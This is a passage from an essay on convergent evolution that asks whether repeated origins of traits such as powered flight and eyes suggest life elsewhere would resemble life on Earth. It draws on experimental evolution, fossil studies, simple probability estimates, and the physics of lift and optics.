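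Selection can also erase the effects of history. In another experiment, researchers took a clone from each of the 12 populations after 2,000 generations and moved its descendants from glucose to maltose, another sugar. At first their fitness on maltose varied widely, but after 1,000 more generations most of that variation had disappeared.

Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 laboratory studies of 17 species to see which pattern was more typical. Replicate populations usually changed in broadly the same direction. They were most alike in overall fitness and less alike in the traits and mutations behind it, which matches the earlier distinction between function, form and detail. Selection was less able to make populations alike again if they had evolved apart for longer or in more different environments.

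The successes in these experiments are weak evidence about other planets. The twelve populations came from one clone and started with identical machinery, so even perfect repetition among them would hardly count as independent. The failures are more informative, because if 11 of these populations can fail for so long to evolve a highly beneficial trait that the twelfth evolved, unrelated lineages presumably can too, although a planet has far more lineages and far more time than a laboratory.

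### Repetition among distant relatives

If much repeated evolution happens because species inherited the same biological machinery, it should be rarer among distant relatives. Ord and Summers (2015), in *Repeated evolution and the impact of evolutionary history on adaptation*, tested this with published reports about animals. Their search of research from 2003 to 2012 found 2,602 articles. They kept the 96 that were relevant and added some cases from other sources. They then counted the cases by how long ago the species had last shared an ancestor.

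Ord and Summers found that reports of repeated evolution were rarer among more distantly related species. If ancestry made no difference, most reports should involve distant relatives, because any large group contains many more distantly related pairs of species than closely related ones. Among mammals whose common ancestor lived within the last 10 million years, similar changes in body form were almost 80 times as common as expected if ancestry did not matter.

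The decline was much weaker for behaviour and physiology than for body form. It was weakest where different structures do the same job, such as fish jaws of different shapes that handle the same food equally well. If the pattern extends to lineages with no common ancestor, we should expect life on other worlds to share functions with life on Earth much more often than anatomy.

The count may partly reflect what biologists choose to study. Most specialise in one group of animals, so they could easily overlook a resemblance between a fish and an insect. Ord and Summers reply that such a bias should affect every kind of trait equally, whereas they found large differences between kinds. Their reply is reasonable but not decisive because, as they acknowledge, people who study anatomy may work on closer relatives, or insist on closer resemblances, than people who study behaviour.

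Genetics helps explain the pattern. *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century* (Orgogozo, 2015) reports that similar traits in different animals, plants and yeasts have often evolved through separate mutations in the same genes. This makes evolution on Earth more predictable, but life with different genes on another planet would lack that source of predictability. Some supposedly independent cases may also depend on shared genes, since 87 of the 96 papers Ord and Summers found had not examined the genetics.

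Bacteria and archaea, two groups of single-celled organisms, are on opposite sides of the deepest split in the tree of life. In *Intermediate stages in the origin of metabolism at a phosphorylating hydrothermal vent*, Mrnjavac, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) compared the structures of enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions, from 552 bacteria and 401 archaea. They traced 166 of the enzymes in core metabolism back to the last common ancestor of all known life, and concluded that each branch had evolved the rest independently. For five reactions, bacteria and archaea evolved enzymes with unrelated structures.

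One of the five reactions makes alanine, an amino acid. The two enzymes have the same function but different forms, and are about as independent as any two solutions on Earth could be. But both branches inherited their need for alanine, because they inherited a genetic code that includes it as a building block of proteins. Life that did without alanine would have no use for either enzyme. We therefore need to ask whether lineages inherited a problem from a common ancestor, as well as whether they inherited its solution.

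### Innovations that seem to have happened only once

The palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij argued in 2006 that many traits thought to have evolved only once, which seem to be the best evidence for contingency, may have evolved more often than we can tell. According to UC Davis' *Life, the Remake*, he reviewed 23 innovations that biologists thought were unique, including feathers, sex, human language and the genetic code, and 55 that had clearly evolved repeatedly. Most of the supposedly unique ones, apart from language, were more than half a billion years old.

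Vermeij argues that innovations can look unique because evidence of other cases disappears over time. Species die out, and many leave no fossils. Many of the repeated innovations are known from only a few specimens of much larger groups, so with slightly worse luck they would have looked unique as well. To take an invented example, suppose a trait evolved six times but only one lineage survives. If each of the other five had a 10% chance of leaving a recognisable fossil, the trait would look unique 59% of the time.

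This shows only that a count of one may be too low. The physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler considered the same problem in 1986. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) explains that they looked for traits that depend on many genes, reasoning that a lineage would be unlikely to lose such a trait without leaving some trace in its descendants. But that does not help with lineages that left no descendants.

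A trait can also be unique because the first lineage to evolve it stopped others from doing the same. Vermeij suggested this for the genetic code. Early organisms swapped genes readily, so once one code was in general use, a later rival could not have spread. *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy* makes a similar case for phototrophy, the ability to get energy from light. Phototrophy evolved twice, early in the history of life, by completely different routes. Those two systems may have filled the available niches so thoroughly that no newcomer could compete, even if a third system could easily have evolved on an empty planet.

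Both explanations make it risky to assume that a rare trait is hard to evolve, but they have different implications for civilisations. If other cases arose and were lost, the trait may have been present in many lineages. If the first case blocked the others, the trait may be common across planets but limited to one lineage on each.

Vermeij has since found that innovation slows down within a group. UC Davis' *Evolution of New Physical Traits in Mollusks Has Declined* describes a 2026 study in which he and Tracy Thomson identified 96 distinct traits in the fossil record of molluscs, the group that includes snails, clams and squid. Of these, 46 first appeared in the group's first 96 million years, or about one every 2 million years. The other 50 appeared over the next 444 million years, or about one every 9 million. Many of the traits then evolved repeatedly. Vermeij sees this as evidence that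 evolution becomes more predictable over time, but Gould would have expected a similar pattern within a group once its body plan was established.

### How much can a count of origins tell us?

Suppose a trait arises at random, at an average rate of λ times per history of life, and that one origin makes another neither more nor less likely. The number of origins then follows what statisticians call a Poisson distribution, and the chance that a history contains none is e^(−λ). Nobody knows λ, so we start with a prior, which is a weighting of its possible values before looking at the evidence. A flat prior treats every value as equally likely. After seeing n origins on Earth, each value of λ has a weight proportional to λ^n e^(−λ), and averaging the chance of no origins over those weights gives:

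P(no origins in a replay | n origins on Earth) = (1/2)^(n+1)

The chance that the trait would be missing from a comparable replay is 1 in 32 if it evolved four times on Earth, and 1 in 4 if it evolved once. A comparable replay lasts as long and gives as many lineages the same opportunities.

These figures assume that the four origins were independent. Suppose they all depended on a set of inherited genes that had evolved only once, early in the history of life. If that history were replayed from the beginning, the genes would have a 3 in 4 chance of evolving, and if they did, the trait would have a 31 in 32 chance. The chance of ending up without the trait would rise from 3% to about 27%. Four origins that depend on the same inherited genes are therefore slightly weaker evidence than one independent origin.

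Observer selection can also distort the estimate. If observers can exist only in histories where the trait evolved, they are guaranteed to find at least one origin. To correct for this, we divide the weight on each value of λ by 1 − e^(−λ), the chance of at least one origin. For a single origin, this raises the chance that the trait never evolves in a replay from 0.25 to about 0.39, because very low rates now fit what we see almost as well as moderate ones. For four origins, that chance rises only from 0.031 to 0.036, because three of the four were not guaranteed.

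Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that the presence of intelligence in our own lineage is weak evidence about how hard it is to evolve. However unlikely intelligence is, any beings who wonder about it will find that it evolved on their own planet. Its appearance in other lineages is better evidence, because humans could have existed to ask the question whether or not octopuses had become good at solving problems.

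But even the octopus is only partial evidence. Octopuses and humans both inherited nerve cells from a common ancestor, and human observers could not have existed if that ancestor had not evolved them. The octopus is therefore evidence about the steps after the two lineages split, but much weaker evidence about the earlier ones. In the example of four origins with shared genes, if observers also could not exist without those genes, the chance of a replay without the trait rises again, from 27% to about 41%.

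The choice of prior matters too. A flat prior assumes in advance that extremely low rates are extremely unlikely. If we have no idea whether a trait arises in most histories or in one out of a trillion, it may be more reasonable to use a log-uniform prior, which gives the same weight to rates between 0.001 and 0.01 as to rates between 0.1 and 1. The chance of no origins in a replay then becomes:

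| Independent origins on Earth | Flat prior | Flat prior, observers need the trait | Log-uniform prior | Log-uniform prior, observers need the trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| One | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.50 | No definite answer |

With four independent origins, the chance that a replay of history would have none is below one in ten whichever method we use. With a single origin that observers needed in order to exist, the log-uniform prior gives no answer, because the weights on ever lower rates add up to infinity. We can get a number only by choosing the lowest rate to consider, and that number depends mostly on the choice and hardly at all on the evidence. If the lowest rate is one origin per thousand histories, the chance of none in a replay is about 86%. If it is one per ten billion, the chance is about 96%.

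The physicist Brandon Carter thought timing could provide evidence that counting could not. In a 1983 argument that Mills and colleagues reconstruct, he noted that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's stable lifetime of roughly 10 billion years. If intelligent observers usually took much less time than that to evolve, we would expect to find ourselves on a younger Earth. Carter saw no direct connection between the pace of evolution and the lifetime of a star, so it would be a strange coincidence if observers usually took about as long to evolve as the Sun lasts. He concluded that they usually take far longer, so most suitable planets never produce them and the few that do tend to do so late.

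Mills and colleagues dispute the assumption that only improbable steps could have delayed human evolution. In their view, the Earth's surface was at first unsuitable for humans and some of the earlier life they depended on, and it took billions of years to become suitable. If they are right, humans may have evolved fairly soon after conditions allowed it, and their late arrival would not show that any step was improbable.

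## What does the repeated evolution of flight show?

In powered flight, an animal propels itself by flapping its wings, whereas a glider can only trade height for distance. Biologists agree on four origins of powered flight, in insects, pterosaurs (extinct reptiles), birds and bats. These origins were not fully independent, and the physics of flight explains only some of what the four groups have in common. If the origins had been independent, the flat-prior estimate in the previous section would give only a 3% chance that a comparable replay produced no fliers.

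### Lift and power

A wing holds an animal up by pushing air downwards. The upward force, or lift, is

L = 0.5 × ρ × v² × S × C

where ρ is the density of the air, v is the wing's speed through it, S is the wing's area and C is the lift coefficient, which depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the oncoming air. Tilting the wing more steeply raises the coefficient until the air no longer follows the upper surface and the wing stalls. Pei, Pittman and colleagues (2020), in *Potential for Powered Flight Neared by Most Close Avialan Relatives*, give 1.6 as the typical maximum for living birds in steady flight.

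In level flight, lift has to equal weight. Near sea level, a 1 kg bird with 0.2 square metres of wing and a lift coefficient of 1.6 must fly at about 7 metres per second or faster to stay up. If the bird doubled in length, width and height, each square metre of wing would have to support twice the weight, and the minimum speed would rise to about 10 metres per second. Larger animals can partly avoid this by growing bigger wings for their size, but longer wings are heavier and harder to keep from bending.

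Flying also takes power, because the animal has to overcome drag. Suppose the 1 kg bird cruises at 10 metres per second and its lift is ten times its drag. Its weight is 9.8 newtons, so its drag is 0.98 newtons. Multiplying drag by speed gives the power needed to overcome it, about 10 watts. Flight muscles make up about 18% of an average flying bird's weight. At 225 watts per kilogram of muscle, the lower of the two figures that Pei and colleagues use, this bird's flight muscles could supply about 41 watts, roughly four times what it needs.

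This margin shrinks as fliers get larger. Larger fliers must fly faster, so they need more power for each kilogram of body weight. They also flap more slowly, because a long wing beating as fast as a short one would overload its muscles and bones. Slower beats mean less power from each kilogram of muscle. If a bird doubled in every dimension, each kilogram of its body would need about 41% more power, while each kilogram of muscle would supply about half as much as before. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of weight, so a bird with a fourfold margin at 1 kg would have none left at 16 kg. The heaviest living flying birds, such as great bustards, weigh about that much. The match is partly luck, since the estimate ignores the extra power needed for take-off.

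Some extinct fliers were much heavier. Martin-Silverstone, Habib and Hone (2020), in *Volant Fossil Vertebrates*, put the largest flying birds at about 75 kg and the largest pterosaurs at nearly 300 kg. Very large fliers can save power by soaring on rising air, but they still have to get off the ground. Martin-Silverstone and colleagues think that launching, rather than staying up, limits a flier's size. Birds jump with their hind legs, which often supply 80–90% of the force at take-off. Pterosaurs probably jumped with all four limbs, which let them use their huge flight muscles as well. Physics limits the size of any flapping animal, but the limit depends partly on how the animal takes off, which depends on its ancestry.

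A hovering insect has no forward speed, so all the speed in the lift equation has to come from beating its tiny wings. Cockell explains that a well-shaped wing isn't enough for many insects, and some use a movement called clap and fling. At the end of the backstroke the wings clap together, which squeezes out the air between them and gives extra thrust. The insect then flings them apart, and the air rushing into the gap strengthens the flow around each wing, which increases lift.

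Many fliers also gain lift from a vortex, a swirl of air that stays attached to the top of the wing near its front edge. *Microraptor reveals specialized gliding capabilities in multiwinged early paravians* (Hefler, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the low pressure inside the vortex pulls the wing up, while the swirling flow delays a stall. With unsteady effects like these, some living animals briefly reach lift coefficients as high as 5.3, more than three times the usual maximum for birds in steady flight.

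### The four origins

The four groups evolved flight at very different times, with wings made of different materials. The dates below are for the earliest known fossil fliers, so flight may be older.

| Group | Earliest known fliers | Ancestors | Wing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insects | About 325 million years ago | Wingless land insects | Thin sheets of cuticle, the material of the outer skeleton, stiffened by veins |
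| Pterosaurs | About 220 million years ago | Reptiles closely related to dinosaurs | Skin and stiffening fibres, stretched from one very long finger to the hind leg |
| Birds | About 150 million years ago | Small feathered dinosaurs | Overlapping feathers attached to the arm and hand |
| Bats | About 52 million years ago | Small mammals that probably lived in trees | Skin stretched across four long fingers |

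All four groups use powerful muscles to flap a light, broad surface that is stiff enough to keep its shape. The three vertebrate groups have more in common. Padian's 1985 review, *The Origins and Aerodynamics of Flight in Extinct Vertebrates*, describes a down-and-forward wingbeat in all three. Each has an enlarged breastbone to anchor the flight muscles, a shoulder braced against it, and a large crest on the upper arm bone where those muscles attach. Each also has a greatly lengthened outer wing, which provides thrust. Gliding vertebrates have none of these features, which suggests that the features evolved for flapping.

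The groups differ in other respects. Insects usually have four wings, while flying vertebrates have two. A bat can change the shape of its wing using its fingers and small muscles in its skin, whereas an insect has no muscles in the wing itself. Living birds steer partly with a fan of tail feathers, bats use a membrane around the tail, and many pterosaurs flew well with almost no tail. Birds have air-filled bones, as pterosaurs did, but bats fly without them.

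Even a feature that all living fliers share may not be necessary for flight. None of them has an upright tail fin like an aeroplane's. Martin-Silverstone and colleagues explain that animals don't need one because they can make controlled turns by twisting their wings. Yet aeroplanes fly well with fins. They also fly without flapping, because an engine can provide thrust without moving the wings.

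Wings made of different materials can have similar outlines. A 2026 comparison, *Hummingbird and Hawkmoth Wing Shape*, found that hummingbird wings were closer in outline to those of two kinds of hawkmoth than to those of most other insects in the sample. Such a fairly specific resemblance between very distant relatives is good evidence that similar ways of flying favour similar shapes. But neither group came close to the best shape on the study's measures, perhaps because those measures did not capture the demands of hovering. Another 2026 study, *Theoretical morphospace reveals mixed optimisation of the avian wing planform*, found that living birds use only part of the range of geometrically possible wing outlines. For example, no bird in its sample had a wing with a slender tip and a robust base.

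### Did other dinosaurs fly?

Birds are the only dinosaurs that everyone agrees could fly, but some of their close relatives had large feathered wings. Pei and colleagues looked for signs of powered flight in 43 kinds of early bird and feathered dinosaur, using two thresholds taken from living fliers. One was a maximum wing loading (body mass divided by wing area) of 2.5 grams per square centimetre. By the lift equation, an animal at that threshold with a lift coefficient of 1.6 would need to fly at about 16 metres per second to stay airborne.

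The other was specific lift, an estimate of how much lift the animal's muscles could sustain for each kilogram of its body. It had to be at least 9.8 newtons, because gravity pulls on each kilogram with that much force. Since muscle rarely fossilises, Pei and colleagues had to assume how much muscle each animal had and how powerful that muscle was.

Nearly all the early birds met both thresholds under the more generous estimate of muscle power. Five dromaeosaurids, members of the family that includes *Velociraptor*, had low enough wing loading, but only two, *Rahonavis* and the four-winged *Microraptor*, could also produce enough lift. *Rahonavis* passed every version of the test, while *Microraptor* fell slightly short in the strictest. The two were on separate branches of the family tree, and their ancestors did not meet both thresholds. Pei and colleagues concluded that the potential for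 powered flight evolved at least three times among dinosaurs, once in birds and twice in dromaeosaurids.

Serrano and Chiappe (2021), in *Independent origins for powered flight in paravian dinosaurs?*, objected that neither measure distinguishes flapping from gliding. They compared living birds and bats with gliders such as flying squirrels, according to the University of Málaga's *Researcher questions whether powered flight appeared on non-avialan dinosaurs* (2021). They did not rule out further origins, but thought the evidence for them was too weak. Pei's team replied that the two measures do separate fliers from gliders when used one after the other. This makes sense in principle, because specific lift depends on muscle power, which gliders need little of. But a fossil glider could still be classed as a flier if researchers assume it had a flier's muscles.

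A later study of feathers supports the critics on one important case. Pei and colleagues had found that *Anchiornis*, which they classed as an early bird, had the potential to fly, though they advised caution. In *Wing morphology of Anchiornis huxleyi and the evolution of molt strategies* (2025), Kiat, Wang and colleagues examined nine fossils that preserve the colour pattern of its feathers. The feathers' dark tips formed bars across the wing, so the tip of a half-grown feather would appear as a spot out of line. The half-grown feathers were in no fixed order, and their positions differed between the left and right wings. Flying birds replace their wing feathers in a regular sequence or all at once. Among living birds, only flightless ones such as the ostrich and the kākāpō replace them irregularly. *Anchiornis* also had 20 to 28 primary feathers, the long ones at the end of the wing, while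 flying birds have 9 to 11. If it was flightless, an animal can meet both of Pei's thresholds without being able to fly.

The figure for flying birds comes from a survey of 346 living species. Field Museum's *The hidden rule for flight feathers* (2024) reports that Yosef Kiat and Jingmai O'Connor combined the survey with fossil evidence and concluded that flight probably evolved only once among dinosaurs, and that some lineages later lost it. However, in their 2025 paper on *Anchiornis*, Kiat and colleagues use "volant" for gliders as well as powered fliers. Gliding could have evolved once and flapping flight several times after that. Kiat and colleagues also call their evidence for early flight tentative, because they had usable records of feather replacement from only three kinds of dinosaur and bird from that era.

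Discoveries in 2026 have not settled the matter. Hefler and colleagues simulated the airflow around a gliding *Microraptor* and found that its front and hind wings worked together to increase lift, but they consider the extent of its powered flight unclear. In Popular Science's *Velociraptor's cousin flew like a flying squirrel*, O'Connor says that *Microraptor* and its close relatives probably glided and could not truly fly. Cockerill's *Discovery of Exquisite Feathered Dinosaur in China* (2026) reports that *Norellraptor*, another member of that group, could probably fly. The study of that fossil concludes that birds and other dinosaurs reached flight by entirely different routes, according to Observador's *Dinossauros e aves desenvolveram capacidade de voo de forma independente* (2026). People's Daily Online's *Jurassic fossil found in east China challenges assumptions about early bird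 evolution* (2026) reports that *Yuezhuornis*, a 150-million-year-old bird, probably did not fly.

Who is right makes little difference to predictions about other planets. Pei and colleagues found that many ancestors of these animals had already come close to the thresholds. They had inherited small bodies, long arms, vaned feathers and shoulder joints that faced sideways. Two or three more origins from that starting point would mostly be what Powell and Mariscal call Gouldian repetitions, which are evidence of how likely feathered dinosaurs were to fly but not of how likely they were to exist.

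The dinosaurs *Yi* and *Ambopteryx* may be more informative, because their wings were made mainly of skin, partly supported by a rod, rather than feathers. Even within one group of dinosaurs, ancestry did not dictate what a wing was made of. *Aerodynamics Show Membrane-Winged Theropods Were a Poor Gliding Dead-end* concludes that they glided badly and left no descendants that flew better.

### How independent were the four origins?

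Pterosaurs, birds and bats all evolved their wings from the same inherited forelimb, which has one bone in the upper arm, two in the forearm, and then a wrist and fingers, as in the human arm. A pterosaur's wing is supported mainly by one finger and a bat's by four, while the fingers of living birds are small and partly fused. The inherited limb already had joints, muscles and nerves, so none of the three groups had to evolve a wing from nothing.

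This shared limb explains some of the similarities among the three groups, such as two wings supported by arm bones. It does not explain why each group developed a large wing surface, a stiff outer wing and stronger flight muscles, since most animals with the same limb have none of these. These features are therefore better evidence of what flapping requires.

Insect wings have a different source. Biologists still debate whether they grew from the insect's back, from lobes at the base of ancestral legs, or from both. Either way, flying insects kept all six legs instead of turning a pair into wings. The last common ancestor of insects and vertebrates lived in the sea more than 500 million years ago and had neither wings nor anything like an arm. But both groups inherited muscles and nerve cells from it, so even this comparison tells us little about life without muscles or nerve cells.

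We can adjust the flat-prior estimate to account for the shared limb. Suppose the limb evolved once, flight then evolved from it three times, and insects evolved flight separately. In a replay from the time of that common ancestor, there is a 25% chance of no flight by the insect route. There is also a 25% chance that the limb never evolves, and if it does, a 1 in 16 chance that flight does not follow. Together, these give about a 30% chance of no flight by the vertebrate route. Multiplying the chances for the two routes gives about a 7% chance of no flight at all, compared with 3% for four unrelated origins.

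Observer selection could raise this figure further. Human arms come from the same limb, and if observers need something like it to exist, the figure becomes about 11%. Flight needs no such correction because observers can exist without it. These numbers are only illustrations, but they suggest that treating the four origins as unrelated overstates the evidence and does not make the conclusion wrong.

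### Why is gliding so much more common?

Gliding has evolved many more times than powered flight, and with a wide variety of surfaces. Flying squirrels stretch skin between their limbs, flying frogs spread webbed feet, and some snakes flatten their whole bodies. Padian illustrates three reptiles, two of them extinct, that support a gliding membrane on long ribs. Khandelwal, Ross and colleagues (2023) note that living gliders have converged on similar postures, because each has to produce enough force to slow and steer its descent.

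Gliding is easier to evolve than flapping flight because it takes few changes, and small ones can help at once. A slightly larger fold of skin slows a fall, and the animal can still climb and run almost as well as before. Flapping flight takes strong muscles, a stroke that produces thrust, a light but stiff skeleton and fine control. These can also evolve gradually, but they make the forelimbs less useful for other things.

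Gliding may have preceded flapping flight in only some lineages. *Palaeoatmosphere facilitates a gliding transition to powered flight in the Eocene bat* supports a gliding origin for bats. The case is weaker for birds, because most gliders have a membrane along the side of the body, whereas a bird's wing joins the body only at the shoulder. *Wing bone geometry reveals active flight in Archaeopteryx* takes this as a sign that the earliest known bird moved its wings actively. Padian thought that birds and pterosaurs both evolved from running animals that never glided, but other researchers favour a gliding stage for birds, pterosaurs and bats.

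If powered flight often evolves from gliding, the small number of lineages that have evolved it suggests that few gliding lineages ever make that step. Flight could still be likely on a whole planet. If each gliding lineage had a 3% chance of evolving powered flight, for example, 30 such lineages would have a 60% chance of producing at least one flier, and 100 would have a 95% chance.

The low count may also have other causes. Existing fliers could have kept gliders from evolving powered flight, as the first phototrophs may have kept out later ones. A flying squirrel that began to flap clumsily would have to compete with birds by day and bats by night. The fossil record may also be missing some early lineages that began to evolve flight. Martin-Silverstone and colleagues point out that the first fliers were probably small, rare and lightly built, and lived in inland forests, where few animals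 fossilise.

The timing suggests that flight was hard for vertebrates to evolve. The first known pterosaurs appeared about 150 million years after vertebrates began living on land, and flying insects had been available as prey for most of that time. By Foote's measure, such a long delay suggests some contingency. However, it is hard to say when conditions first suited flying vertebrates, and insects had evolved flight at least 100 million years before pterosaurs did.

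Flight is therefore likely to recur, but in only loosely similar forms. Where air is dense enough and animals benefit from leaving the ground, some lineage will probably evolve broad, light surfaces that it beats to stay up. The origins of flight on Earth give much less reason to expect feathers, two wings or a wing built on fingers. They also don't show that a flying lineage will keep the ability, since many birds have lost it on islands.

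## What does the repeated evolution of eyes show?

Animals have evolved eyes many more times than powered flight, and some of the results are very alike. People who expect life elsewhere to resemble life on Earth therefore often cite eyes as an example. But all animal eyes use light-sensing machinery that seems to have evolved only once, and the number of separate origins depends heavily on what counts as an eye.

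### How an eye forms an image

An animal with a single light-sensitive cell can tell day from night but not where the light is coming from. If dark pigment shades one side of the cell, the animal can find the brightest direction by turning its body. With several shaded cells facing different ways, it can compare their signals instead of turning. These cells form an eye, which the zoologist Nilsson defines in *The Evolution of Eyes* as a group of light receptors that together distinguish light from different directions. Each receptor contributes one point of the image, like a pixel in a digital camera.

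The narrower the angle each receptor views, the sharper the image can be. In a shallow pit lined with receptors, each one may view as much as 90 degrees, according to Land (2000), in a lecture also called *The Evolution of Eyes*. A deeper pit with a smaller opening narrows the angle but lets in less light. A lens avoids this trade-off by collecting light across a wide opening and focusing the light from each direction onto one spot.

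Even a perfect lens cannot focus light to a point. Light waves from different parts of the opening interfere with each other, an effect called diffraction, and this spreads every point of the image into a small disc. The smallest angle an eye can resolve is roughly

α ≈ λ / D

where λ is the wavelength of the light, D is the diameter of the opening and α is in radians (one radian is about 57 degrees). For light of 500 nanometres, in the middle of the visible range, a bee's lens 0.025 mm wide has a limit of 0.02 radians, or a little over one degree. That is about the width of a thumbnail at arm's length. The human pupil in daylight is a hundred times wider, so its limit is a hundred times finer, at about 0.7 arcminutes. An arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree.

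The other limit is the supply of light. Light arrives as particles called photons, which reach a receptor at random. If a receptor catches 100 photons on average, the count typically varies by about 10, which would hide a 1% difference in brightness. To detect a difference that small, the receptor has to catch about 10,000. A receptor that views half the angle in each direction catches a quarter of the light, so a sharper eye needs a wider opening, a brighter world or a longer exposure, which blurs anything that moves.

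Nilsson estimates that eyes without lenses could not get much beyond 10 to 50 pixels before they ran short of light. He therefore thinks the first lenses mainly made the image brighter, and that sharp focus came later. Once an eye has a good lens and receptors that absorb most of the light, it can improve much further only by getting bigger. The largest known eyes, those of deep-sea giant squid, are 27 cm across.

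### Camera eyes and compound eyes

Receptors that face different directions can line the inside of a cup or cover the outside of a bulge. The cup leads to a camera eye like ours, in which all the receptors share one lens. The bulge leads to a compound eye like a bee's, which has many small units, each with its own lens. In the most common type of compound eye, each unit supplies one pixel of the image.

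Diffraction is much harder on the compound eye. To resolve an angle α, each of its lenses has to be about λ/α wide. Neighbouring units must also point in directions that differ by α, and on a round eye of radius R, lenses of width D do so when α = D/R. Combining the two conditions gives

R ≈ λ / α²

For light with a wavelength of 500 nanometres, a compound eye that resolves one degree needs a radius of about 1.6 mm, which suits an insect. One that resolves one arcminute, roughly as well as a person, needs a radius of about 6 m. Doubling the sharpness of a compound eye makes it four times as wide, because each lens has to be twice as wide and each row needs twice as many lenses, whereas a camera eye only has to double in size.

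Land recounts that Henry Mallock calculated in 1894 that a compound eye would have to be 12 m across to see as sharply as a human eye. In 1976 Kuno Kirschfeld pointed out that the comparison was unfair, because human vision is that sharp only at the fovea, a small area near the centre of the retina. A compound eye whose sharpness fell off in the same way towards the edges could use smaller lenses, spaced at wider angles, over most of its surface. Kirschfeld's version was about 1 m across, which is still far too big for a human head.

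No insect resolves much better than a quarter of a degree, yet by sheer numbers the compound eye is the most successful type. Insects can also make camera eyes. Tiger beetle larvae have camera eyes with about 6,300 receptors each, roughly as sharp as the compound eyes they have as adults. Land suggests that insects are stuck with compound eyes because a compound eye gives the brain an upright image and a camera eye gives it an inverted one, so a lineage that switched might have to pass through a stage in which it saw badly. He is not wholly convinced, because the ancestors of spiders appear to have made the switch.

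Physics therefore rules out a compound eye as sharp as a human's on any animal of ordinary size, but it does not determine which type of eye a lineage will have. Compound eyes would not necessarily prevent a species from making tools, because an eye that resolves one degree can pick out details a third of a millimetre wide from 2 cm away. The species would mainly be worse at seeing distant things.

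Physics constrains the lens of an underwater camera eye much more tightly. A ball of uniform material ruins the image by bending the rays at its edge too strongly. In the 1880s Ludwig Matthiessen showed that a fish lens avoids this because it is densest at the centre and gradually less dense towards the surface. Such a lens focuses at about 2.5 times its radius, whereas a uniform one focuses at about 4 times, so biologists can tell the two apart with a simple measurement. Land found the 2.5 ratio in four phyla, or major groups of animals: vertebrates, molluscs such as the octopus, one family of swimming worms and one genus of small crustaceans. He knows of no eye that still uses a uniform spherical lens to form an image.

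This resemblance is more detailed than any the four groups of fliers share, and it has a clear physical cause, but it does not extend to the rest of the eye. An octopus's retina develops from its skin, while a vertebrate's develops from its brain and faces backwards, so the nerve fibres leave through a blind spot. Fish also pack their light-sensitive molecules into modified cilia, the tiny hairs that many cells use for swimming, while octopuses pack theirs into microvilli, finger-like folds of the cell surface.

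Some animals form images without relying on lenses. A scallop has up to about a hundred small eyes, each with a curved mirror at the back that focuses light onto the retina in front of it. The compound eyes of lobsters and shrimps contain tiny square boxes with mirrored sides. The boxes have to be square because two mirrors that meet at a right angle send light back towards its source from a wide range of directions, and mirrors that meet at the wider angle of a hexagon's corner would not.

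### How many times have eyes evolved?

The best-known count of how many times eyes evolved comes from a 1977 survey by Luitfried von Salvini-Plawen and Ernst Mayr. They compared features that rarely change within a lineage, such as which tissue the eye grows from, which way the receptors face and whether the receptors use cilia or microvilli. They concluded that light-sensing organs had evolved independently in at least 40 lineages, and later writers often quote a range of 40 to 65.

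Most of those organs are pigmented pits less than a tenth of a millimetre across. Land estimates that only about a quarter of the 40 lines, or about ten, led to eyes that can resolve an image. With a few exceptions, good eyes occur in only three phyla: molluscs, arthropods and chordates (the group that includes vertebrates).

The number of times eyes evolved in jellyfish and their relatives also depends on how an eye is defined. Picciani, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Convergent Jellyfish Eyes Reveals Extensive Differences in Expression*, count at least nine separate origins in this group. They treat any patch of light receptors next to shading pigment as an eye, which includes simple spots that Nilsson's definition might exclude. At least six of the origins are in one class, the hydrozoans, whose eyes range from pigment spots to eyes with lenses. Box jellyfish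 represent only one origin, but they have image-forming eyes and use them to guide their behaviour.

| What counts | Separate origins in animals |
|---|---|
| Sensing light with opsins, the light-sensitive proteins in animal eyes | 1 |
| A light-sensing organ, however simple | At least 40 |
| An eye that can resolve an image | About 10 |
| A spherical lens with the 2.5 ratio | At least 4 |
| A compound eye with square mirror boxes | Probably 1 |

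The counts fall as the description becomes more specific, except in the first row. Light sensing is the most general trait in the table, but its count is only one because later lineages inherited it. The mirror boxes also have a count of one, possibly for a different reason, so traits with equal counts may not have been equally likely to evolve.

The table also leaves out non-animal eyes. Powell and Mariscal note that even some single-celled organisms have camera-type eyes with a lens. They add that image formation is broader than vision, since bats form images of their surroundings from echoes and some fish do so with electric fields. Only a few kinds of wave or field may be suitable for forming images.

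### How long does an eye take to evolve?

Darwin admitted that he found it hard to see how natural selection could have built an eye in small steps. In *A pessimistic estimate of the time required for an eye to evolve* (1994), Nilsson and Susanne Pelger laid out a possible series of steps and calculated how long they would take. The series starts with a flat patch of light-sensitive cells, with a transparent protective layer above and dark pigment below. The patch sinks into a cup, and then the cup's rim closes in to leave a smaller opening. Finally, part of the transparent material becomes denser until it forms a graded lens, and the eye's proportions change to bring the image into focus. Each step makes the image a little sharper, so selection can favour all of them.

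Nilsson and Pelger divided the whole sequence into changes of 1% in a length, a width or a density. They needed 1,829 such changes, which multiply together to a factor of 1.01^1829, or about 80 million. They then estimated how much selection could change a trait in one generation by multiplying three deliberately cautious figures:

- heritability, the share of the variation that offspring inherit: 0.5
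- the intensity of selection: 0.01
- the variation within the population, relative to the average: 0.01

The product is 0.00005, or a change of 0.005% per generation. The number of generations, n, is then the solution of

1.00005^n ≈ 80,000,000

which is about 364,000. Small sea animals often take about a year to reproduce, so a lens eye could evolve from a flat patch in less than half a million years. If selection worked at only a hundredth of that rate, the answer would be about 36 million generations, which is still short compared with the more than 500 million years for which eyes have existed.

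The calculation starts with light receptors, pigment and a transparent layer already in place. It assumes that suitable variation never runs out, that sharper vision is always an advantage and that the nervous system can use each improvement. Nilsson and Pelger chose the route themselves and calculated how long it would take, so they did not show that evolution would find it. But living sea snails have eyes at most of the stages, including an open pit in limpets, a pinhole in abalones and a lens in the murex, so we know that the intermediate forms work.

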